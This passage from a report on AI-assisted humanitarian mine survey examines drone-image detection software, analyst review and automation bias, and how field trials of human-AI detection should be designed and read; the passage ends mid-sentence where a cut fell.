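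People also need to judge whether a team can reach an area safely. Mine Action Review's *Colombia Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) describes how security deteriorated sharply as armed groups split and fought over territory. Demining organisations there adopted a new national standard for rapid work in high-risk areas. A map built on older data doesn't show whether a team can safely drive up a valley this month. If the team can't go, the square should stay on the list as unsurveyed.

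The national authority also has to decide what counts as a priority, because a score estimates the chance of finding mines, not the harm they would do. A path that 200 people use every day may deserve a visit before a ridge that nobody climbs, even if the ridge is four times as likely to be mined. The reward in RELand's selection step depends only on scores and distances, so someone has to add the path's importance by hand or change the formula. Someone also has to choose the cut-offs between risk levels that determine the colours on a map. With the cut-offs used in the Afghan study, one model rated 71% of the points in the remote area as high or very high risk, which doesn't help anyone choose among them. Cirillo and colleagues follow earlier researchers in leaving the cut-offs for real operations to demining experts.

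Communities will want to know why they have to wait. Dulce Rubio says the partner organisations asked for an interpretable model for this reason. RELand shows which features matter across the whole training set, such as whether land is used for livestock, but this does not explain why a particular village received a low score. Villagers also cannot see the map, because the researchers restrict access in case armed groups misuse it.

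Surveyors therefore need the authority to move a square up the list based on testimony alone. When they postpone a square because of its score, they should record why and set a date to review it.

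## How an analyst checks the machine, and how the check fails

When software searches drone photographs for mines, an analyst usually reviews its marks before they go on a map. The analyst can check and reject a wrong mark fairly easily, but a missed mine is much harder to catch because no mark shows where to look.

### From upload to hazard map

Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), a humanitarian organisation that has cleared mines in Ukraine since 2022, used to search its drone images by eye. Staff went through each stitched map frame by frame, marked every suspected mine or other piece of evidence, and used the coordinates to outline hazardous areas. In December 2023 NPA began using two commercial services that mark the images automatically. Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* describes how NPA works with one of them, Safe Pro AI's SpotlightAI.

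A user uploads the photographs to a web application, which stitches them into a map and proposes points where it has detected ordnance on the surface. The analyst looks at each point and marks it as confirmed, suspect or removed. The points then go into NPA's mapping system, each with its coordinates and a picture. Survey teams combine them with interviews and other evidence to outline the hazardous area.

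By October 2025, NPA had run more than a million photographs through SpotlightAI and confirmed over 17,600 points, or about one for every 57 photographs. Manual analysis takes three to four minutes per photograph, according to *Norwegian People's Aid Cuts Ukraine Landmine Survey Times by 90%* (2024), a case study by AWS, the Amazon subsidiary that hosts the software. At that rate, a million photographs would take one analyst at least 25 years. SpotlightAI needs a fifth of a second for each, but people still have to review its proposals. In a six-week comparison of two NPA survey teams, the team with SpotlightAI spent 46 person-hours on drone imagery, compared with 44.5 for the team without it.

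In this loop, no one has to search the photographs that the software left unmarked. An analyst may happen to notice a missed mine beside a proposed point or somewhere on the stitched map, but Htut describes no step for finding missed mines.

### What two searchers find together

Suppose 100 mines are visible in a set of photographs. The software marks 90 of them, and the analyst correctly confirms 95% of those. Together they find

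0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

The software misses ten mines. Because the analyst reviews only the software's marks, even a skilled analyst cannot raise detection above 90%. The review removes false alarms, but the analyst also wrongly removes the marks on another four or five mines.

Now let the analyst also read every photograph before seeing any marks. On their own, this analyst finds only 80% of the mines. If every find by either searcher stands, the pair misses a mine only when both of them miss it, so together they find

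1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 98%

If the analyst still had to confirm the software's extra finds, the figure would be 97.1%.

Software in the field may fall short of 90%. Safe Pro's model detected 87% of the munitions on a test range in Hungary, according to *AI supports specialists in battlefields by detecting landmines and other unexploded ordnance*. In Kiprinform's *HALO Trust uses AI and remote machinery to speed up demining efforts* (2026), a spokeswoman for the HALO Trust, a large demining charity, put the accuracy of its image analysis at around 70%. If that means HALO's software finds 70% of visible mines, the total would be 66.5% with the confirming analyst and 94% with the analyst who reads everything.

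These calculations assume that the two searchers' misses are independent. In practice, a mine half covered by grass is hard for both to find. The table keeps the same averages of 90% and 80% but divides the mines into two groups.

| | Mines | Software finds | Analyst finds | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 80 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| Half hidden | 20 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 80 | 8 |

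Together, the analyst and the software now find 92 mines instead of 98, only two more than the software found alone. If all ten mines the software missed were among the 20 the analyst missed, the analyst's reading would add nothing.

The overlap between what people miss and what software misses seems to vary. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, a study of chest X-rays, radiologists missed eight of 65 lung nodules and masses, and the software found seven of those eight. This suggests that they have very different blind spots, though the number of cases is small. But all three AI systems in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* detected fewer lesions as the lesions became less visible, with the sharpest drop among the faintest. Drone analysts also struggle with faint targets, so they may miss some of the same ones as the software.

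Threats that both the person and the machine miss are hard to count, as security X-rays show. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* lists 8,627 images that should have been rejected. Inspectors wrongly cleared 840 of them and the software wrongly cleared 339, but the list contains no image that both wrongly cleared. Among the images that inspectors correctly rejected, the software caught 7,448 and missed 339. At the same ratio, the 840 images that only the inspectors missed would imply about 38 more that both missed. Either the inspectors and the software made remarkably different mistakes, or the expert who reviewed the images also overlooked some contraband.

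A demining organisation could do the same calculation on its own images, but shared blind spots make the estimate of missed mines far too low. In the table above, the software and the analyst both find the same 78 mines, the software alone finds another 12, and the analyst alone finds another two. The calculation gives 12 × 2 / 78, or about 0.3 mines missed by both, when the true number is eight.

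Searchers who use different equipment should share fewer blind spots. Crowther and Shepel report that in the UNDP trial in Ukraine, every surface item was found by at least one team, although the best camera-only team found 78%.

### How many candidates the analyst has to review

Lowering the software's threshold is another way to find more mines, but it gives the analyst more false marks to review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and Ientilucci (2026) at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) counted these extra false marks in hyperspectral imagery of seven PFM-1s in a test field.

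Each detector started with a reference spectrum that researchers had measured from a PFM-1 on the ground. It ranked every spot in the image and proposed the six most mine-like ones that were at least 32 centimetres apart. A simulated analyst checked them. Whenever a spot held a mine, the program updated the reference with the spectrum of that mine's central pixels in the image, because a mine's colours from the air differ somewhat from those measured on the ground. The cycle repeated with six new spots each time until the detector had found all seven mines.

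In the table, the two accuracy scores describe each detector once it has the final reference spectrum.

| Detector | AUC | Average precision | Reviews to find one mine | Five mines | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cosine estimator | 0.999 | 0.314 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Constrained energy minimisation | 0.995 | 0.255 | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| Matched filter | 0.995 | 0.155 | 16 | 27 | 38 |
| Spectral angle mapper | 0.828 | 0.010 | 1 | 9 | 2,897 |
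| Spectral angle mapper, centred | 0.755 | 0.080 | 3 | 136 | 4,558 |

If each review took half a minute, an analyst would need less than five minutes with the best detector and 38 hours with the worst.

The AUC, often reported as ROC-AUC, hides much of this difference. It is almost the same for the top three detectors, yet the matched filter needed more than four times as many reviews as the adaptive cosine estimator. The reason is again the size of the background. With 5.9 million background pixels, an AUC of 0.995 means that, on average, about 30,000 of them rank above a mine pixel. The adaptive cosine estimator's AUC is less than 0.004 higher, but that reduces the number to about 7,700.

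Another flaw of the AUC is that it gives equal weight to every mine pixel, including faint ones at the edges, although an analyst needs only one high-scoring pixel to find a mine. Average precision is more sensitive to false alarms but has the same flaw. The centred version of the spectral angle mapper had eight times the average precision of the ordinary version, yet it required about 1,700 more reviews to reach the last mine. Lekhak and colleagues recommend reporting the number of reviews directly.

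Deciding when to stop is harder for a real analyst, who doesn't know how many mines there are, than in the simulation, which was given the total and stopped at seven. With the ordinary spectral angle mapper, the simulated analyst confirmed six mines within 36 reviews and then rejected more than 2,800 spots in a row before reaching the seventh. A real analyst would almost certainly have stopped long before that. With the matched filter, the first 15 spots were all empty, so an analyst who gave up after two empty batches would have found no mines. Lekhak and colleagues suggest setting a review budget, a minimum score or a limit on reviews that find nothing, but any of these can leave mines behind.

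The simulated analyst also never made a mistake, because it used the known positions of the mines. A real analyst's mistakes would do more damage in this loop than in NPA's. The program does not propose a checked spot again, so it would permanently drop any mine the analyst wrongly rejected. If the analyst wrongly confirmed a green leaf as a mine, the program would add the leaf's spectrum to its reference for finding mines.

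### Why people miss what they rarely see

Jeremy Wolfe and other psychologists have shown that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. In Wolfe's first experiments, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

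Software that sorts photographs worsens this problem for anyone who reads the unmarked ones, because it leaves fewer mines among them. If ten of 5,000 photographs show a mine, and the software correctly marks nine and wrongly marks 100 others, about 8% of the marked photographs show a mine. Only one of the 4,891 unmarked photographs does, or 0.02%, a far lower rate than in Wolfe's experiments. Reading all the unmarked photographs at three minutes each would take about 245 hours. An analyst who normally finds 80% of mines may do much worse on them. If the analyst found only 40%, the pair in the earlier example would find 94% of the mines instead of 98%, even if their misses were independent.

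Even 8% is low enough to cause trouble when the analyst confirms marks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the prevalence effect disappeared when people only had to pick the item that looked most like the target. In a later experiment by other researchers, people picked an item and then decided whether it was a target, and the effect returned at the second step. NPA's loop has the same two steps, but the software picks the items and the analyst makes the decision.

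People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. They may give up searching sooner or demand stronger evidence before accepting something as a target. Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for a T or an O among similar shapes. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those cases they had never looked at the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

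Long hours could add to this, though short laboratory sessions are a poor test of fatigue. An analyst needs three to five days to go through the images of an average minefield, according to The HALO Trust's *Using drones and AI to eradicate landmines*. A mammogram experiment in *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) took about half an hour.

Finding one mine can also make an analyst more likely to overlook the next. This error is well known in radiology and baggage screening, and it matters in mine clearance because mines often lie in groups. Software may not have the same weakness. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested two general-purpose AI models, Claude and GPT-5.5, on counting the letter T in crowded images, and neither showed a tendency to undercount as the number of targets grew. Counting letters on a screen is different from finding mines in grass,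 but the result is a reason to have software count the items in a photograph once an analyst has confirmed one.

### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. An analyst makes an error of commission by confirming a stone as a mine because the software marked it, and an error of omission by skipping over a mine because the software did not mark it. *Black Box Warning* gives an example of commission from cardiology, where clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

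The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They also saw ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
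|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI did.

Errors of omission are the greater danger in demining. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested them more directly in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, alone in the first session and with made-up AI results in the others. For four X-rays that showed cancer, the made-up result was "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when reading alone and 33.0% when they saw the false result. They missed 20.7% when the made-up results also included boxes around suspicious areas in the X-rays labelled abnormal.

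Those numbers are rough because they include only five radiologists' results, and each radiologist read the four X-rays once per session. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But an earlier study cited by Bernstein and colleagues had a similar result. When a detection aid failed to mark a cancer in a mammogram, 21% of readers using the aid found the cancer, compared with 46% of those reading without one.

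Drone analysts may not be misled as often as the radiologists in these two experiments, who had reason to think that the AI was accurate. An analyst who has just rejected 50 stones in a row may trust the software too little and mistakenly reject a real mine. Trust that unmarked photographs contain no mines is harder to correct, because the analyst seldom learns when one did.

The wording of the software's output seems to matter. Patterson and Kunar had 152 students look for cancers artificially inserted into 10% of a set of mammograms, with a computer aid that flagged two-thirds of the cancers. Some students saw a message only when the aid suspected cancer, while others also saw messages such as "Cancer Absent". Students relied too much on the aid in every version, but they missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only for suspected cancers. For drone images, this suggests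 that the software should add no message to a photograph in which it finds nothing, rather than label it "no ordnance detected".

*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses evidence that a wrong mark may also lead people to stop looking too soon. A false alarm on a stone would then be more dangerous if the same photograph contained an unmarked mine.

### Reading the photographs first

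One remedy is for the analyst to search a photograph before seeing any marks. Radiologists often work this way with older detection aids, and in laboratory experiments that Patterson and Kunar cite, this worked better than showing the marks from the start.

Readers still change correct answers after seeing wrong ones from the AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers interpreted X-rays themselves and then saw the AI's interpretation. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). On these figures, seeing the AI's answer improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. But that calculation treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, which a demining organisation should not do.

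A simple safeguard is to save the analyst's first reading and require a reason for deleting any mine from it. This would also show whether the analyst had looked again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when trainee radiologists became more or less confident without changing their answer, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

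Letting analysts choose when to see the marks is less promising. Participants in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* chose to see them in only 34% of trials, and having the option helped little.

Reading the photographs first takes an analyst as long as working without software. This is hard to justify for a million photographs used to locate contaminated areas, since one confirmed mine is enough to change an area's status. It makes more sense for the much smaller number of photographs intended as evidence that land is safe.

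An easier measure is to tell analysts how the software fails. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that people who knew about a detection aid's drawbacks relied on it less but still benefited from it. A survey team could give its analysts the detector's miss rate on similar ground and show them pictures of mines it has missed.

### Sampling unmarked photographs and planting targets

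Analysts can also read a random sample of the unmarked photographs. If they read 300 and find nothing, it is unlikely that more than 1% of the unmarked photographs show a mine (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). In a set of 4,891, 1% would still be 49 photographs. If the analysts notice only half the mines, the limit doubles to about 2%. A sample of this size can therefore show that a detector is failing badly on the local soil, but it will probably not reveal the occasional missed mine. Adding photographs taken close to confirmed mines would make analysts more likely to find missed mines, but a team should count those photographs separately from the random sample.

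Because mines are rare in unmarked photographs, analysts need a way to stay alert. Many airports insert pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare, gives screeners frequent feedback and measures their performance.

People miss targets more often when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. One of the few remedies with good experimental support is to show people bursts of frequent targets and give them feedback. Researchers have also tried showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering, but none of these removed the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies and only the bursts with feedback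 helped, though they also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with planted targets scattered through the task, and the two worked equally well. In their first experiment, students searched 250 images for a T among similar shapes, and one in ten images contained it. Either way, adding 50 images, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the original targets without raising their false alarms. In an eye-tracking experiment, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

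The improvement did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. When students looked for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding Os. They had learned from the planted targets where to look. An analyst who keeps seeing planted PFM-1s may get better at finding them but not at finding an improvised device made from a cooking pot. Planted pictures need to cover the range of devices analysts might meet, including partly hidden ones.

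If a team adds the pictures before running the detector, the detector will mark many of them and the analyst will only have to confirm the marks. Adding them afterwards, to photographs the detector left unmarked, tests whether the analyst is searching. The team must then remove every planted mine before exporting the points to the hazard map.

### Letting the software abstain

The software could also refer doubtful cases to an analyst instead of labelling every case "mine" or "no mine". The dig lists on US ranges already had a category for signals the analyst could not classify, and crews dug those up.

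To do this, the software needs a measure of its own uncertainty. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, tested one. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training is over. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image many times, here 100, so that each run uses a slightly different network. The average output is the prediction, and the spread is the uncertainty:

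uncertainty = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the output of run i, ȳ is the average and N is the number of runs. If the runs mostly agree, the uncertainty is low.

The network sorted simulated pictures into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. It classified all the clean test pictures correctly, so the researchers had no ordinary mistakes with which to test the uncertainty score. To cause mistakes, they altered a picture of a grenade in ways that people can't see but that fool neural networks.

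| Picture | Classification | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 0.222 |
| Altered by one method, three strengths | Wrong | 0.278, 0.434, 0.555 |
| Altered by another method, two strengths | Wrong | 2.454, 5.614 |
| A different picture, with noise | Correct | 0.839 |

The uncertainty rose with every alteration, which is encouraging. But the noisy picture, which the network classified correctly, had a higher uncertainty score than three pictures it misclassified. A threshold of 1 would miss those three errors, while a threshold of 0.25 would refer them and the noisy picture to an analyst. A needless referral takes only a few minutes, so the lower threshold would be the sensible choice in demining. Lekhak and colleagues set no threshold and say that setting one would require tests on real images.

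Abstention could help more if the photographs the software is unsure about include many of the mines it missed. In the earlier example, the software missed ten of 100 mines. Suppose it refers a tenth of the photographs to an analyst, and these show six of the ten missed mines. The analyst, who finds 80% of the mines in the photographs she reads, would add about five, raising total detection from 85.5% to 90.3%. In a set of 5,000 photographs, reading the referred tenth would take 25 hours. If the software chose photographs no better than at random, the same 25 hours would add less than one mine on average.

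RIT's network classifies objects that somebody has already located, so it produces no uncertainty score for a mine that a detector missed. Safe Pro has partly addressed this with a heat map that shows how likely its model is to detect explosives at each location. A survey team could use this map, or Baur's estimates based on vegetation, to record some ground as unsearched.

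## What trials show about experts working with AI

No demining organisation seems to have published how many mines its analysts miss in drone photographs with and without software. The most complete field study of AI-assisted survey is Htut's report on Norwegian People's Aid (NPA) in Ukraine, which measures hours worked and hazardous land confirmed. A survey team using SpotlightAI confirmed about twice as much land per hour as a team without it. However, the two teams worked in different villages, and the SpotlightAI team also flew its drones for twice as long.

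### A year of survey records

Htut first looked at NPA's records from November 2023 to February 2025. In the year after the staff finished their training, NPA used SpotlightAI on 13.4% of its survey sites, and the software played some part in 76.4% of the land NPA confirmed as hazardous. Htut divides the second figure by the first to suggest that the software's impact was disproportionate to its use by a factor of up to 5.7.

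If the 13.4% of sites where teams used AI held 76.4% of the confirmed hazardous land, an average site with AI had about 21 times as much of it as an average site without. Software that marks photographs is very unlikely to have caused that difference. Teams probably used it mainly where they already expected to find ordnance. When a team in Ukraine finds no evidence at a site, it records no hazardous area and recommends removing the site from the database, so it may never have a reason to photograph the place in detail.

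The land totals are also doubtful. The usage data came from the vendor, Safe Pro AI, and can include the same ground twice if a clearance team photographs it again before starting work. In September 2024, the hazardous land processed with SpotlightAI exceeded the total that NPA's survey teams recorded that month. In January and February 2025, when snow prevented new flights, the teams ran a backlog of old photographs through the software.

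The longer-run totals don't fit together well either. Htut attributes 52.5 million square metres (5,250 hectares) of confirmed hazardous area to work with SpotlightAI up to October 2025. NPA puts all the hazardous land it identified in Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, by any method, at "more than 51 million" square metres, and it had no AI service before December 2023.

### Two teams for six weeks

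The second part of the study directly compared two NPA teams doing their normal survey work in the same region from 1 August to 8 September 2025, one with SpotlightAI and one without. NPA randomly assigned each village to only one team.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 11 | 4 |
| Land assigned (m²) | 1,090,000 | 800,400 |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Confirmed hazardous land (m²) | 18,655 | 39,072 |
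| Share of assigned land confirmed | 1.71% | 4.88% |
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Hours analysing drone images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Hours on "other activities" | 123.5 | 78 |
| Land confirmed per person-hour (m²) | 57.66 | 119.85 |

Each team spent about 162 hours per hazardous area, and Htut concludes that the software did not make survey faster. But Htut sees gains in efficiency, because the team with AI confirmed 2.08 times as much land per hour, and in accuracy, because it confirmed 2.85 times as large a share of its assigned land.

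The efficiency figure depends on the sizes of four hazardous areas. The teams' totals differ by about two hectares, which could be a single field. Random assignment would even out such differences over hundreds of villages, but with only 15 villages, one team can easily get the more contaminated ones. Every other NPA survey team in Ukraine was using AI by then, but Htut did not record their hours, so there is no way to tell how much two teams with the same equipment normally differ.

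The accuracy figure has a deeper problem. A team that correctly finds ten villages free of ordnance gets no credit for them, while a team that draws its outlines too wide gets a higher score. Htut's own introduction says that accurate evidence lets teams draw "tighter" outlines, which would lower the score. Ukrainian clearance records show how far a mapped area can be from the truth. According to Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026), teams in 2025 cleared 41.40 square kilometres that surveyors had listed as suspected or confirmed to hold cluster munition remnants, and 38.40 of them held none. (Some of that land may have held other ordnance.)

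Htut also counts the items found per callout (a visit to deal with reported ordnance). The team with AI found 31 items in four callouts, and the other team found 23 in 13. The difference reflects where the ordnance lay more than how well each team spotted it, since a visit to one shell in a garden lowers the average however good the team is.

Flying time may also explain the difference in confirmed land. The team without AI confirmed 1,382 square metres per person-hour of flying, and the team with AI confirmed 1,447, only 5% more. Longer flights may have revealed more contamination, or a team with more contamination to map may have needed to fly longer. In either case, two teams with identical software could have produced the same difference in confirmed land.

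The AI did seem to speed up image analysis. The team without AI spent 3.3 hours on analysis for each hour of flying, and the team with AI spent 1.7. If both took photographs at the same rate, the software roughly halved the time needed to analyse them. At the first team's pace, the second team would have needed 89 hours instead of 46.

Even that would have shortened its whole survey by only 12%, because most of the work is travel, interviews, planning and reports. The saving is also slightly smaller than the 45.5-hour difference in "other activities", which Htut does not break down. A saving of this size might therefore not show up in the totals, which fits Htut's finding that survey as a whole got no faster.

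Earlier publicity reported much larger gains. Safe Pro Group's *Safe Pro's Artificial Intelligence Delivers 800+% Productivity Surge in Ukraine Demining Surveys* announced preliminary results from NPA's work, including 850% more confirmed hazardous area per hour and 300% faster survey. Htut's final figures were 108% more area per hour and no gain in speed. The company called the research independent, although Htut presented it with Baur, who co-founded the Safe Pro subsidiary that makes the software. GICHD's report on the 2025 conference where they spoke also cited NPA's experience as evidence that AI can help identify hazardous areas faster.

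The study shows that a large demining organisation can use this kind of software routinely in a country at war, and it gives weak evidence that analysts review photographs faster with it. It gives no evidence on whether they miss more or fewer mines, because nobody searched the villages again for ordnance the teams had overlooked.

### Other trials in the field

The UNDP trial in Ukraine measured how many items were missed, because the organisers had recorded where they put each one. All seven teams surveyed the same simulated minefield. UNDP's *Humanitarian mine action trials show promise of innovation in Ukraine* (2024) reported best detection rates of 78% for surface items, around 70% for metal and buried items, and 62% for plastic items. No team achieved all of these rates. According to Crowther and Shepel, the team with the best results for surface and plastic items used only cameras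 and found 57% of the metal items. The team with the best results for metal and buried items added a magnetometer and found 54% of the plastic items.

A second area covered 5.75 hectares and contained only six items, which is closer to what a survey team would usually face. Faulty equipment, wind and wartime flight bans kept four of the seven teams from surveying it. One of the other three found the only PFM-1 there with the help of AI object recognition, an impressive result but one based on a single mine.

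Crowther and Shepel conclude that people are still needed for the final review of the data. This is reasonable, but the trial could not test it because each team brought its own drone, sensors, software and analysts, and the organisers scored them together. A team's 78% result could reflect excellent software and a careless analyst, or the reverse.

The HALO Trust's public figures are mostly about speed. In Sandboxx News' *Ukraine is the world's largest minefield*, HALO research officer Matthew Abercrombie said an analyst might need two days to search drone images of a couple of hectares. He estimated that software could do it in about an hour, but HALO did not yet have a finished tool. In 2026, HALO gave an accuracy figure of around 70% without defining accuracy.

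Kryvova, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) describe two trials of sensors for buried ordnance in *Field testing and evaluation*. In one, FSD flew a ground-penetrating radar over a Ukrainian training site where the targets had been buried for more than six months, so freshly dug soil would not affect the results. FSD's staff found every target, but they also had false alarms, which increased when the soil was wet. They analysed the data themselves, usually taking 30 to 40 minutes for each 25-square-metre box. A hectare would take at least 200 hours at that rate, which is probably why FSD recommended trying AI next.

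The other trial tested the American method of sorting signals from buried objects at five live sites in Ukraine. Compared with a large-loop metal detector, the system, called APEX, rejected 80% to 85% of the clutter at two sites with cluster submunitions and 98% at a site with metal anti-vehicle mines. The trial team reports that it reliably detected metal hazards as small as a 23-millimetre projectile at depths of up to 15 centimetres. But the team does not report how many of the rejected signals came from ordnance, which deminers would then leave in the ground.

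In Cambodia, the national demining centre and the technology company NEC are testing a risk map with Japanese support. GICHD reports that the model reached more than 90% agreement with real mine locations and that field validation was still under way in late 2025. This figure does not measure how the model compares with surveyors, who might have picked the same places.

An early experiment with disarmed PFM-1 landmines came closer to comparing people with software. According to Columbia News, researchers spotted about three-quarters of the mines in thermal images, and training computers to search raised the rate to 90%. Neither figure measures how well a person would do working with the software.

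None of these trials compares what an analyst misses alone, what software misses alone and what the two miss together. MAG (the Mines Advisory Group) does not appear to have published a trial that does.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Researchers have made that comparison many times in other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on tasks that included medical diagnosis and sorting images. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. To put such different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

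g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). The table instead compares these combinations with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

| Experiments | g against the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
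| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better at the task, would have worked better still. The bottom two rows come from one group of researchers, who ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% at identifying birds in pictures. Their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews rose from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

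The pattern seems to hold for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results included a test of the AI alone. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI did different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to show whether it helps. The newer analysis leaves out ordinary classifiers, so the older one is probably the better guide to mine detectors.

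Searching photographs for mines is a decision task, so the average result is discouraging. But it is unclear whether the analyst or the software is better alone, and the answer probably depends on the site. One of the Binghamton models found 85% of labelled mines in familiar images and 14% at new places. An analyst who finds 80% would do slightly worse than the model on the familiar images but far better at the new places. The analyst would need to know which case applies, but survey teams have seldom measured the detector's recall locally.

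How a team combines the analyst's finds with the software's may matter more than either average. If the team keeps every find from both, it will miss no more mines than the software alone. But if the analyst only checks the places the software marked, the team can't find any mines the software missed. In most of the pooled experiments, people made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer. The experiments used many different scoring methods, which often gave misses and false alarms equal weight.

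The right comparison also depends on what an organisation has to decide. If the national authority requires a person to review the images, the organisation needs to know whether software helps that person, and the general evidence shows that it usually does. An organisation deciding whether to drop the review needs to compare software alone with a person using software.

Experiments on human-AI teams resemble mine clearance even less. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) counted 58 team arrangements in published experiments. Of these, 34 paired one person with one AI, most commonly to play a game. A minefield survey result, by contrast, passes through a drone pilot, an analyst, a team leader and quality inspectors, any of whom might catch an error or assume that someone else has caught it.

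### A trial that could answer the question

Organisers would need one piece of ground on which they know the position of every item, and one set of drone photographs of it. They would then have the photographs searched in four ways:

- Analysts search without software.
- The software searches alone, at a threshold that the organisers fix in advance.
- Analysts check only the software's marks, as at NPA.
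- Analysts search first and then see the marks, and every find by either stands.

Several analysts should take part, because one could be unusually good or bad. Each should use a different method on each part of the site, so that nobody sees the same photograph twice and remembers where the mine was. The site has to be new to the software, or the trial would measure its performance on familiar soil. Some of the devices should also be missing from its training data.

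The ground should also be mostly empty, since frequent mines would keep analysts unusually alert. Crowther and Shepel's experience also suggests putting the items out weeks or months beforehand and mapping the existing scrap first. Scrap on the UNDP range interfered with their calculation of the false alarm rate.

Trial organisers should count each mine once, however many photographs show it, and record how visible it was. They should report misses, false alarms per hectare and hours of work together, because otherwise a method could look better just by marking more of the ground. Someone other than the vendor should hold the record of where the mines are.

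The trial would need many more items than UNDP's 27. Suppose analysts find 80% of the items without software and 90% with it, with 12% found only with the software and 2% only without it. Only the items found with one method and missed with the other can show which method is better. With 150 items, there would be 18 found only with the software and three found only without it. If the methods were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance fewer than two times in 1,000. With 27 items, the split would be about three to one or three to nil, and even three to nil would occur by chance one time in four. These odds assume that each item is independent, but analysts differ and the same grass can hide several mines, so a real trial should have more than 150 items.

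The seeded field in Oklahoma has about 150 inert items, and *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* came with the public release of all 34 sets of sensor data. The field and its data would be adequate for a rehearsal, but the items lie in a grid on only 400 square metres, so an analyst would soon learn where to expect the next one. Developers may also have trained their software on the public images.

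NPA could find some of each method's misses sooner by checking photographs it has already taken with the other method. It could run the images from the team without AI through SpotlightAI, and ask analysts who have not seen the software's marks to search the other team's images by eye, which would take perhaps 90 hours. When deminers later clear the four hazardous areas, they may also find surface items that both methods missed. Mines outside those areas would stay unknown, because nobody plans to clear that ground.

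## How much testing would justify relying on the machine alone

A trial with 150 items could show whether software helps an analyst, but not whether it can safely work without one. Even if the software found all 150, it might still miss up to 2% of mines in the long run. That is more than 20 times the miss rate that, in the earlier example, justified leaving dismissed signals in the ground.

### What a perfect score proves

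Suppose a detector misses a share m of mines, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that it finds all n mines in a test is

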